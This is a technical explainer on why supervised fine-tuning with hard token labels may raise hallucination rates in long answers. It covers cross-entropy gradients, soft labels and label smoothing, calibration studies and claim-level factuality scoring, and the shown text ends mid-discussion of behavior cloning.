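# Why supervised fine-tuning with hard token labels can amplify hallucinations in multi-sentence generation

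## How fine-tuning on token targets works, and how errors in long answers are counted

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a pretrained large language model, called a base model, into one that answers questions and follows instructions. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In SFT, it learns to reproduce answers to prompts, some written by people and the rest by other models. Some answers contain mistakes, and many state facts that the base model never learned well.

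Hallucinations are fluent statements that are false or unsupported, and several groups of researchers have found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can make them more frequent. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) attribute part of the problem to training targets that treat one exact token as certain and every alternative as wrong. They argue that such targets make a model imitate poorly supported statements too confidently, and that the errors then spread from sentence to sentence. Their argument combines claims about training, knowledge and the way long answers develop, but most experiments test only one of these at a time.

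### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Generation then works in a loop, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain: the system picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. For a prompt *x* and an answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ and so on up to *T*,

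$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where *y*₍<t₎ stands for all the answer tokens before position *t*.

Take an invented example. A prompt asks for a short biography of Ilse Marrow, and the training data contain this answer:

> Ilse Marrow was **born** in **Kelderby**. She **attended** **Kelderby Grammar School**. Her **first job** was as a **reporter** at the **Kelderby Courier**.

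Every statement in the answer is true, but the base model cannot recall where Marrow was born. The school and the newspaper both depend on the birthplace, because Marrow studied and first worked in her home town. The tokens in bold carry facts, while the rest carry grammar and style or repeat the name from the prompt. Xu and colleagues mark fact-carrying tokens in much the same way, by matching each small factual statement to the parts of the answer that express it, such as names, numbers and their predicates. Ordinary SFT gives every token of the answer the same weight.

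What training lowers is the cross-entropy loss, which measures how far the model's probabilities lie from a target distribution. If *q*(*v*) is the target probability of token *v*, the loss at position *t* is

$$\ell_t = -\sum_{v} q(v)\,\log p(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A hard label, or one-hot label, sets *q* to 1 for the token in the written answer and to 0 for all others. Every term but one then vanishes, and the SFT loss becomes the average negative log probability of the answer's own tokens:

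$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Pretraining uses the same loss. In an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe SFT as much smaller in scale than pretraining, typically several passes over an instruction dataset at a small fraction of the cost.

Some made-up numbers show where the loss comes from. Count each word of Marrow's first sentence as one token, and the full stop as another, which makes seven. Suppose the base model gives "Kelderby" a probability of 0.02, "born" 0.5 and each of the other five tokens 0.9. The sentence as a whole then has a probability of about 0.006. The seven losses, in natural logarithms, add up to 5.13, and "Kelderby" alone contributes 3.91 of that. So about three quarters of the loss comes from the one fact the model lacks. That part of the loss approaches zero only as the probability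 of "Kelderby" approaches 1. (The gradient of the loss, which determines how strongly each training step moves the probabilities, belongs to the next section.)

### Soft labels and teacher forcing

A soft label spreads the target probability over several tokens. The distribution usually comes from another model or from an earlier copy of the model being trained. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (Nguyen, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "The student did well in", where a hard label might put all the probability on "physics" and a soft label would leave some for "maths" and "arts". With a soft label, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the target distribution, so training no longer pushes the probability of one token toward 1. In their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues add a soft-label term to the ordinary hard-label loss, so they compare a mixture of soft and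 hard labels with hard labels alone.

In their example, several continuations are acceptable, but only one town can be Marrow's birthplace. If the model that supplies the soft label gives London 0.3, Leeds 0.2 and Kelderby 0.05, the spread reflects that model's lack of knowledge. Training on that label would make the student model less certain but would hardly teach it the correct town. Whether soft labels make answers more accurate or only less confident therefore depends partly on which tokens they soften.

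SFT also relies on teacher forcing, which means that at each position the model receives the correct preceding text from the written answer, even if it would have written something else. When training reaches "She attended", the context already contains "Kelderby", which makes the name of the school fairly easy to predict. In use, the model continues from its own text, so if it has just written that Marrow was born in Leeds, it must continue from Leeds. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias, and it matters for the argument that one error leads to the next.

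### Three meanings of "unsupported"

Researchers call a training target "unsupported" in three situations that call for different remedies. The target may be false, as when the written answer says Marrow was born in Leeds. It may lack evidence in the prompt, as when the answer correctly gives "Kelderby" but the newspaper profile in the prompt never mentions a birthplace. Or it may be true and well documented, but the base model cannot recall it, as in the biography above.

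*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) treats a claim's support by evidence and the model's knowledge of it as independent properties. For example, a written answer in the paper's training data correctly states that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. But when questioned about this claim ten times, the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, answered 27% every time, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. A false target can also repeat a false claim that the base model has already learned. Below, an *unsupported target* is one that is false or lacks evidence, and an *unknown target* is one that the base model cannot reliably recall, whether or not it is true.

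Researchers can't directly observe what a model knows, so they have to test whether it knows a claim. Becker and colleagues write five questions about each claim and sample two answers to each question. They count the claim as known if at least two questions get an answer that confirms it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. By this test, Qwen3-4B-Base did not know 20.6% of the factual claims in their dataset of 3,468 prompts and answers.

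The test misclassifies some claims. One claim was that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596, and nine of the ten answers gave the right year. The test still classed the claim as unknown, because the questions also asked for the city and three answers named the wrong one. Such errors add some noise to any experiment that compares known with unknown targets.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

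A long answer is rarely all true or all false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in biographies by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore score atomic claims, the smallest statements that a checker can verify on their own. Their method, also called FActScore, has two steps: it splits an answer into atomic claims and then compares each claim with a chosen source, in their case Wikipedia. The supported share is the answer's factual precision:

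$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of all claims}}.$$

A model's FActScore is the average of this figure over its answers. The formula gives every claim equal weight. Min and colleagues also assume that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate and that the source does not contradict itself, so they chose biographies, which contain dates, places and jobs.

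Suppose a fine-tuned model writes that Marrow was born in Leeds, attended Leeds Grammar School and first worked as a reporter at the Leeds Courier. A checker might extract four claims: the birthplace, the school, the occupation and the employer. Only the occupation is right, so factual precision is 25%. The wrong birthplace may have led the model to the wrong school and employer, but the score would be the same if the three errors were independent.

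Min and colleagues faced a related problem. Their human annotators labeled a claim "irrelevant" if it merely elaborated on an earlier unsupported claim. For instance, after a biography wrongly credited a singer with a part in a television show, they gave this label to the claim that the program was a television show. The published figures add up only if such claims are counted in the denominator, where they lower the score just as false claims do.

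The choice of source also matters, especially for obscure people. Min and colleagues took 30 claims about rarely mentioned people that Wikipedia did not support, searched the whole web, and found support for three. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic checkers with human judges who had full internet access, using 786 claims from biographies. FActScore, which uses a single Wikipedia page, matched the judges' verdicts on 70% of claims. SAFE, which runs several Google searches per claim, matched 84%, but took almost half an hour and cost about $0.49 per answer. The paper's own checker, BAFE, checks Wikipedia first and searches Google only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. It matched 89% and cost about $0.07 per answer.

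Min and colleagues report that their best automatic estimates came within two percentage points of the human score. The estimates could be this close even if many verdicts on single claims were wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. Wrong verdicts cancel less reliably when researchers study whether one particular error in an answer led to another.

### How refusals can raise a score

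A model can also decline to answer. Min and colleagues leave refusals out of the average, while Becker and colleagues count each one as a fully supported answer, which can raise the score a lot. If a model writes two biographies of ten claims each, with four supported claims in each, its score is 40%. If it then refuses one of the two prompts and answers the other as before, its score rises to 70%, the average of 100% and 40%, even though the number of supported claims has dropped from eight to four.

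Becker and colleagues saw something similar on a large scale when they asked for biographies of 500 people. They compared standard SFT with their own method, Recall Rewrite, which removes unknown claims from the training answers and replaces some answers with refusals.

| Biographies of 500 people | Standard SFT | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
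| Supported share of claims in the answers given | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| FActScore, with refusals as fully supported | 34.1 | 76.4 |

The score more than doubled while the number of supported claims fell by about half. By a rough calculation, refusals alone could have raised the standard model's score to about 67, with some 2,500 supported claims, if it had refused to answer questions on 250 randomly chosen people and answered the rest as before. If we exclude refusals, as Min and colleagues do, Recall Rewrite scores about 52 and standard SFT about 34.

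The remaining gap is real, but it does not necessarily mean that the model writes better biographies of the same people. Becker and colleagues found that the model refused almost only when asked about people on whom the standard model hallucinated, so the remaining answers are about easier subjects. They attribute the higher score to a more cautious policy, not to better writing at equal coverage. That caution helps users who would rather have no biography than a false one. When a FActScore is used as evidence of what a model knows, the refusal rate and the number of claims should be reported with it, as Min and colleagues also recommend.

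### Two other measures of hallucination

Some of the evidence about SFT comes from tests that check a model's output against a supplied text rather than against the world. Nguyen and colleagues have models summarize news articles and measure whether each summary is faithful to its article. If an article wrongly states that Marrow was born in Leeds, a summary that repeats the error counts as faithful, and one that corrects it to Kelderby does not. Xu and colleagues use a detector of this kind for part of their evaluation. Such tests can show that a change in the labels keeps a model closer to a supplied text, but they give only indirect evidence about biographies that a model writes from memory.

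Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, define a hallucination more narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They ask the base model short questions, such as the capital of a state, under several prompts, and keep the questions it always or never answers correctly. They then train on a mixture of known and unknown facts and test the model on known facts held out of training. A wrong answer about Marrow's birthplace would not count as a hallucination here, because the model did not know the birthplace before fine-tuning. The test would instead detect whether learning about Kelderby had made the model forget some other fact. This measure isolates lost knowledge well, but the answers are a few words long, so it cannot show how errors develop over several sentences.

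Researchers have proposed four explanations of how training on answers like the Marrow biography could lead to more factual errors:

- Hard labels push the probability of each target token toward 1 and so make the model overconfident, including where it is wrong.
- Targets beyond the model's knowledge teach it to supply a plausible town, school or employer when it cannot recall the real one.
- Learning new facts disturbs the stored facts that resemble them, so that the model loses answers it used to get right.
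- An early error becomes part of the text from which the model continues, and makes further errors in the same answer more likely.

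## The case that hard labels make a model overconfident

The simplest explanation of why SFT leads to false statements is that the form of the training targets causes them, whatever the targets' content. Nguyen and colleagues give this explanation in full, and Xu and colleagues give much the same one. When the hard label after "The student did well in" is "physics", training lowers the probability of "maths" and "arts" as if they were mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues argue that, over many examples, the model learns to give reasonable alternatives too little probability and becomes overconfident in its predictions, including the wrong ones.

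Another argument against hard labels uses the principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes set out in 1957. Under this principle, anyone reasoning from partial information should use the most spread-out probability distribution that fits it. The words "The student did well in" don't reveal the subject, so a hard label that assigns all the probability to "physics" adds an assumption the context doesn't support.

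A model trained on hard labels can and does learn different probabilities for the same word in different contexts, because the loss at each position depends on the preceding text. Another of their arguments is weaker for this reason. They point out that "country" is a much better continuation than "continent" after "She lives in a", while both would fit after "America is a", and they say that hard labels ignore this difference.

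### How a label moves the probabilities

The gradient of the loss shows exactly what a hard label does. Let *z*ᵥ be the model's score for token *v*, also called its logit. The softmax function gives *p*(*v*) = exp(*z*ᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(*z*ᵤ). If we put this into the cross-entropy loss and use the fact that the target probabilities sum to 1, we get

$$\ell = -\sum_{v} q(v)\,z_v + \log\sum_{u} e^{z_u}.$$

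When we differentiate with respect to *z*ᵥ, the first term contributes −*q*(*v*) and the second contributes *p*(*v*), so

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - q(v).$$

The gradient for each token's score is the token's predicted probability minus its target probability. Training moves the score in the opposite direction, so the score rises if the predicted probability is below the target and falls if it is above.

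Suppose the model considers only three towns for Ilse Marrow's birthplace, and the written answer correctly gives Kelderby. The table compares a hard label with a soft one. The new probabilities assume that one training step changes each score by exactly the size of its gradient. (In a real model, a step changes weights that all contexts share, so the effect is less tidy.)

| | Leeds | Kelderby | London |
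|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model's probability | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Hard label | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient | +0.40 | −0.65 | +0.25 |
| Probability after one step | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Soft label | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Gradient | +0.10 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| Probability after one step | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Training on the soft label stops raising Kelderby's probability once it reaches 0.50, but training on the hard label keeps raising it toward 1. At 0.99, the hard label still gives a gradient of −0.01.

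For a hard label, the push on the target token is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token, so the push is strongest when the target is least likely. In the earlier example, the base model gave "Kelderby" a probability of 0.02, so the push is 0.98, compared with 0.1 for a grammatical token with a probability of 0.9. The push also doesn't depend on whether the target is true. If the written answer had wrongly said Leeds, the push on Leeds would have been 0.60.

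A probability near 1 is justified for this one fact, because Marrow was born in Kelderby. The training makes the model overconfident only if the model becomes equally certain about people whose birthplaces it never learned.

### Why hard labels can still teach uncertainty

A collection of hard labels can represent uncertainty even though each label names only one token. Suppose "The student did well in" occurs 100 times in the training data, followed by "physics" 60 times, "maths" 25 times and "arts" 15 times. If the model gives "physics" a probability of *p*, the average gradient on its logit is *p* − 0.60, which is zero when *p* is 0.60. In general, if *r*(*v*) is the share of cases in which token *v* follows, the average gradient is *p*(*v*) − *r*(*v*), and the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those shares.

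Statisticians call a loss a proper scoring rule if its average is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. With such a loss and enough varied examples, hard labels convey the uncertainty that they seem to discard.

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested this directly by fine-tuning 12 models to produce random numbers from a named distribution. They trained one version of each model on soft labels computed from the full distribution and another on hard labels, using 16 freshly drawn numbers per prompt in each of two epochs (passes through the data). On types of distribution absent from training, the sampling error of Qwen3-14B fell from 0.246 to 0.097 with soft labels and to 0.116 with hard labels. The hard-label version used about ten times as many updates, but when the number of updates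 was equal, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable.

Hard labels even made the models spread their probability more widely on some other requests. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for a random city, animal or other item, the original Qwen3-14B put 90% of its probability on an average of 3.5 possible first tokens. That number rose to 194 after hard-label training and 536 after soft-label training. These requests have many right answers, though, unlike a question about a person's birthplace.

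On questions with one right answer, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. If fewer are right, the model is overconfident. Calibration doesn't require any context to appear twice in the training data, because it compares confidence with accuracy across many different questions.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) explain in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* why ordinary training might produce calibration even though real models never reach the true probabilities. They prove that a model is close to calibrated if no simple adjustment of its predictions would lower the loss by much. For example, if a model gives 70% confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time, lowering its confidence on those answers would reduce the loss. Good training should already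 have made such an easy improvement.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues extend the argument from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). Their theory predicts calibration after any cross-entropy training, including SFT, as long as the test questions resemble the training data and the model can anticipate which answers it is likely to give. To test this, they sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without first reasoning in writing.

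### What can go wrong in fine-tuning

The proper scoring argument concerns the average loss on new examples like those in the test. SFT often differs from that setting in at least three ways.

The first is repetition. A biography dataset usually has one answer for each prompt, and training often goes through the dataset several times. On the first pass, the label for Marrow's birthplace is new to the model, so a confident wrong guess produces a large loss. On later passes, the model can lower the loss by memorizing that label. Its confidence on the training data then no longer depends on how accurate it would be about unfamiliar people.

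The second is a gap in knowledge between writer and model. The writer of Marrow's biography may have looked up her birthplace, and so had good reason to state it without hedging. The model is trained on the statement without the source. If all the training answers are like this, confident wording always accompanies a true claim in the data, but it may not when the model writes about someone else.

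Finally, the test may differ from the training data. For example, a model fine-tuned on English conversations may have to answer exam questions in Yoruba. Li, Qiu and colleagues give a related reason for doubt in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. They argue that cross-entropy on hard labels is the classical best choice for training from scratch, but fine-tuning starts from a model that already has relevant knowledge, and the fine-tuning targets can be long and noisy.

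In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on multiple-choice science questions. They used six mixtures of questions whose answers the model knew and questions whose answers it didn't. When it trained only on known questions, test accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising until it averaged more than 85% even on wrong answers. When it trained only on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together and calibration was better.

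The gradient helps explain this. If the right answer already has a probability of 0.9, the label still pushes the probability up, even though accuracy on that question can't improve. Here the overconfidence came from known facts, which counts against the idea that it comes mainly from hard labels on unknown ones. However, Wang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which are much easier than naming a town from memory.

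*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports a similar but less consistent pattern in other fine-tuned models. For many outputs, the average log probability rose from one epoch to the next while quality fell. But this kind of overconfidence was more common than the opposite error in only 10 of 18 combinations of model and dataset.

### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

Most studies of calibration report the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

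$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where bin *B*ₘ holds |*B*ₘ| of the *N* answers. If a model gives 90% to each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, its ECE is 0.20.

Chat models are generally worse calibrated than the base models they come from. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six pairs on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. On average, the tuned models were 3.7 percentage points more accurate, but their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.131 higher. The increase in ECE ranged from about 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.32 for Gemma 3 4B.

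We can't isolate the effect of SFT from these figures, because developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning or other training on preferences. Nakkiran and colleagues evaluated the stages separately for one family of models based on Mistral-7B. The version trained with SFT alone was better calibrated than the version that also went through direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This is evidence that hard labels don't cause all the overconfidence of chat models.

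Good calibration doesn't prevent hallucination either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that a calibrated base model must make some errors, and that these follow naturally from training with cross-entropy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.40 to its top guess for a person's birthplace. If it always names its top guess, it will be wrong 60% of the time in such cases without being overconfident.

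### Label smoothing

Label smoothing offers a cleaner test of hard labels, because it softens them without using another model. A fraction *β* of the target probability is spread evenly over all *K* tokens in the vocabulary:

$$q(v) = (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[v = y] + \frac{\beta}{K},$$

where **1**[*v* = *y*] is 1 for the token in the written answer and 0 for the others. With *β* = 0.1, the push on "Kelderby" now ends at a probability of about 0.9. The remaining 0.1 goes to every token alike, so Leeds gets no more of it than "banana". Smoothing therefore changes how certain the label is but adds no knowledge about towns.

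Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three models on each of three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing. These are their MMLU results for one of the datasets, Tulu3:

| Model | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, hard labels | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0.096 | 0.028 |
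| LLaMA3-8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Gemma2-2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |

Label smoothing lowered the calibration error on MMLU in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. But with hard labels, the error ranged from 0.038 to 0.353 even though the labels were equally hard in every case, so the model and the data must also matter a great deal. Smoothing helped the smaller LLaMA3 models less. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to the models' large vocabularies and small internal representations, which limit how strongly they can concentrate probability on one token.

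Smoothing would lower the confidence of any overconfident model, so its success doesn't show that hard labels caused the overconfidence. Comparing the tuned models with the base model gives better evidence. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base version of Gemma2-2B had an ECE of 0.051 on an exam in 42 languages. After SFT on the OpenHermes dataset, the ECE was 0.317 with hard labels and 0.044 with smoothed ones, while accuracy was almost the same (37.2% and 37.0%). In this case, SFT made the model much more overconfident with hard labels but not with smoothed ones.

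Hard-label SFT doesn't always worsen calibration. On a harder exam in 29 languages, Mistral-7B was slightly better calibrated after hard-label SFT than before it. But the overconfidence did spread to languages with little or no fine-tuning data. In Yoruba, which was absent from the data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. The argument about hard labels depends on this kind of transfer, in which training makes the model more certain in areas where it has learned nothing new.

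Wang and colleagues found that smoothing the labels of unknown questions hurt performance, so they smoothed only those of known questions. On the science questions, this cut Llama3-8B's ECE from 0.112 to 0.025 and left accuracy about the same (85.6%, compared with 84.8%).

In all these experiments, softer labels made the models less overconfident but hardly more accurate. The effect on the text depends on how the system picks its tokens. If it always takes the most likely one, the answer is Leeds whether its probability is 0.40 or 0.95. If it samples, raising the probability from 0.40 to 0.95 makes Leeds appear in 95% of answers instead of 40%, which is worse if Leeds is wrong and better if it is right. Overconfidence also makes it harder to use low probabilities as a warning that a claim is doubtful.

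### The experiments with a larger teacher

To test the link to hallucination, Nguyen and colleagues first checked whether hard-label fine-tuning makes models more confident in wrong answers. They fine-tuned four models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, and recorded the negative log probability of the chosen letter whenever it was wrong. All four models were already very confident in their wrong answers before fine-tuning, and Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B became more confident afterwards.

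| CommonsenseQA accuracy | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.8% | 48.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 76.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 20.6% | 19.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 21.3% | 20.4% |

This evidence is thin. Pythia and Falcon score about as well as random guessing, which would get 20%. The prompts differed as well as the training, because only the original models were given example questions. The test also looks only at wrong answers, but measuring calibration requires right answers too, and no model in the test was trained on soft labels.

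The main experiment uses knowledge distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from the output probabilities of a larger teacher. Nguyen and colleagues paired Llama-2-7B with a 13B teacher, Llama-3.1-8B with a 70B teacher and Qwen2.5-7B with a 32B teacher. All were chat models to begin with. They first fine-tuned each teacher on Dolly, a dataset of instructions and answers, and then trained the students on the same data with the loss

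$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}.$$

By the gradient formula, keeping the hard-label term is equivalent to training on a single mixed target where the teacher's share is *α*/(1 + *α*). This share is 91% for *α* = 10, 50% for *α* = 1, 9% for *α* = 0.1 and 1% for *α* = 0.01.

The students then summarized news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and XSUM, two datasets not used in their fine-tuning. A model measures factual consistency by checking whether the article supports the summary. Factual rate comes from a classifier based on how much attention the student paid to the article while generating the summary. The table gives both as percentages, with the standard deviation across runs. *α* = 0 means ordinary SFT.

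| Student | *α* | CNN/Daily Mail: consistency | CNN/Daily Mail: factual rate | XSUM: consistency | XSUM: factual rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 86.3 ± 1.2 | 94.8 ± 1.3 | 73.8 ± 1.7 | 91.2 ± 3.2 |
| | 0.1 | 87.4 ± 0.7 | 95.4 ± 0.9 | 75.0 ± 1.4 | 90.4 ± 3.5 |
| | 1 | 87.4 ± 1.0 | 94.4 ± 1.3 | 75.2 ± 1.3 | 89.6 ± 3.7 |
| | 10 | 87.7 ± 0.4 | 93.9 ± 0.4 | 76.2 ± 1.5 | 89.7 ± 1.5 |
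| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 93.5 ± 0.5 | 80.7 ± 2.2 | 79.2 ± 1.3 | 59.1 ± 1.4 |
| | 0.01 | 93.3 ± 0.6 | 79.2 ± 3.3 | 79.1 ± 1.3 | 60.5 ± 1.0 |
| | 0.1 | 93.3 ± 0.7 | 78.4 ± 4.2 | 79.2 ± 1.3 | 59.9 ± 0.7 |
| | 1 | 93.8 ± 0.2 | 78.0 ± 3.9 | 80.9 ± 0.1 | 59.6 ± 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 92.3 ± 0.9 | 89.5 ± 0.7 | 76.0 ± 0.9 | 71.6 ± 2.2 |
| | 0.01 | 92.3 ± 0.9 | 89.4 ± 0.7 | 76.0 ± 1.2 | 71.9 ± 2.1 |
| | 0.1 | 92.3 ± 0.9 | 89.6 ± 0.6 | 76.4 ± 0.8 | 72.4 ± 1.5 |
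| | 1 | 92.5 ± 1.0 | 90.2 ± 1.2 | 77.6 ± 0.5 | 73.6 ± 1.9 |

At the highest *α* for each student, factual consistency is higher than with ordinary SFT in all six comparisons. The gains are 1.6 to 2.4 points on XSUM and 0.2 to 1.4 on CNN/Daily Mail. Most of these gains are about as large as the spread across runs, which used different learning rates and batch sizes. Factual rate falls in three of the comparisons. For Llama-2-7B on XSUM, consistency rises from 73.8 to 76.2 while factual rate drops from 91.2 to 89.7, so whether hallucination went down depends on the measure.

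A third measure, ROUGE-L, counts word overlap with a reference summary. It rose slightly for Llama-2-7B (from 28.0 ± 0.30 to 28.8 ± 0.21 on CNN/Daily Mail) and changed little for the other models. Scores on general reasoning tests also stayed about the same.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an article about the rugby player Josh Strauss joining the club Sale Sharks. The Qwen student trained with ordinary SFT left out the transfer and wrote a history of the club. The distilled student summarized the article but added that Strauss had signed a "two-year contract", although the article doesn't give the contract's length. Nguyen and colleagues call this a minor refinement, but it is a hallucination by their own definition.

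Even the clearer gains may not come from soft labels. A 70B teacher has more knowledge than an 8B student and probably summarizes better, and its probabilities pass on some of that ability. The Llama-2 student also trained on answers its teacher had generated, so its targets differed in content as well as form. A teacher with no extra knowledge would make a fairer comparison. Kaplan and colleagues use an earlier copy of the student, though their aim is to preserve facts it had already learned. Nguyen and colleagues also don't report how confident the distilled students were, so their experiment doesn't show whether softer labels lowered confidence.

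A smaller experiment compared existing models of 350 million to 1 billion parameters, some trained with distillation and some without. On the question sets TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, the distilled versions usually overlapped more with the reference answers. For example, ROUGE-L for Bloomz-560M on HotpotQA rose from 16.8 to 19.2, but the distilled OPT-350M did worse on TruthfulQA by all four measures. Word overlap is a poor guide to truth, however, since "born in Leeds" and "born in Kelderby" share most of their words.

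### Soft labels and the recall of facts

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied faithfulness to a source, not errors about the world. Soft labels can be a disadvantage when a model recalls facts from memory.

He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, studied mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model continues to predict text from a smaller, higher-quality corpus. They trained a 1B-parameter student model on hard labels, on a teacher's soft labels and on mixtures of the two. Soft labels improved reasoning, but every model trained with them did worse on open-ended factual questions than the model trained on hard labels alone. The gap narrowed after fine-tuning, and with larger teachers it sometimes reversed.

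He and colleagues trace the problem to the facts that the student still has to learn. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most certain about, but only 5% of those it was least certain about. So the teacher's labels were vaguest for the facts the student hadn't learned. For the least certain group, an equal mixture of hard and soft labels pushed the correct token up about half as strongly as a hard label did.

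The Marrow example gives almost the same figure. If the teacher gives "Kelderby" a probability of 0.05 and the student gives it 0.02, averaging the teacher's probability with the hard label sets the target at 0.525. The push is then 0.505, compared with 0.98 for the hard label alone.

The best label may therefore depend on the token. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) distinguishes "bridges", where the prediction must be exact, from "gardens", where several continuations are acceptable. Hard labels worked better at bridges because they suppressed risky deviations, and soft labels worked better in gardens because they preserved variety. "The student did well in" is followed by a garden. Marrow's birthplace is a bridge, and a softer label there helps only if the model would otherwise become certain of towns it doesn't know.

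## The case that targets beyond the model's knowledge teach it to guess

The argument about hard labels would apply even if the model had learned every fact in its training answers before fine-tuning. Another argument is that if those answers state facts the model hadn't learned, fine-tuning may teach it to state facts of that kind whether or not it has learned them.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk at Berkeley that fine-tuning a model on answers it doesn't know encourages it to make things up. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, he treats the base model as a store of facts from pretraining, and fine-tuning as learning how to turn those facts into answers. Suppose the fine-tuning data pair a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that already has this fact learns to output something it knows. But if the data also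 include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the base model never learned that it is *Solo*, the model learns to answer without knowing the answer, even though the target is true.

Researchers call this kind of training behavior cloning because the model learns to copy a demonstrator. Schulman expected the same problem when the demonstrator is another model. ChatGPT's answers contain many facts that a small model hasn't learned, so training the small model on those answers should teach it to hallucinate more.

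Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument and distinguished two possible results of training on an unknown answer. The model may memorize that one answer, which does little harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may generalize and learn to produce plausible answers without knowing them. Goldberg was not convinced by the complaint that SFT punishes acceptable alternatives to the written answer, because supervised training works well in practice. That complaint is close to the argument against hard labels.

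One reader of Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, the SFT models hallucinated less than the base models. But that result came from tasks with a supplied text, such as summaries, and Goldberg's argument covers only questions that a model must answer from memory. Other readers argued that if training updates all the weights, it may add the missing fact, as pretraining does. The model could then write about *Solo* without guessing. Whether this happens depends on how easily SFT adds facts, which experiments can measure.

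### Imitating a writer who knows more

Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, had already made a more general version of the argument. A demonstrator often acts on information that the model lacks. Let *h* stand for this hidden information, such as Marrow's birthplace, and *x* for the text that the demonstrator writes. The best imitation available to the model gives the text a probability of

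$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h),$$

where *P*(*h*) is the probability that the model gives to each possible birthplace. Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to drawing a birthplace at random according to *P*(*h*), and then writing as if one had looked it up.

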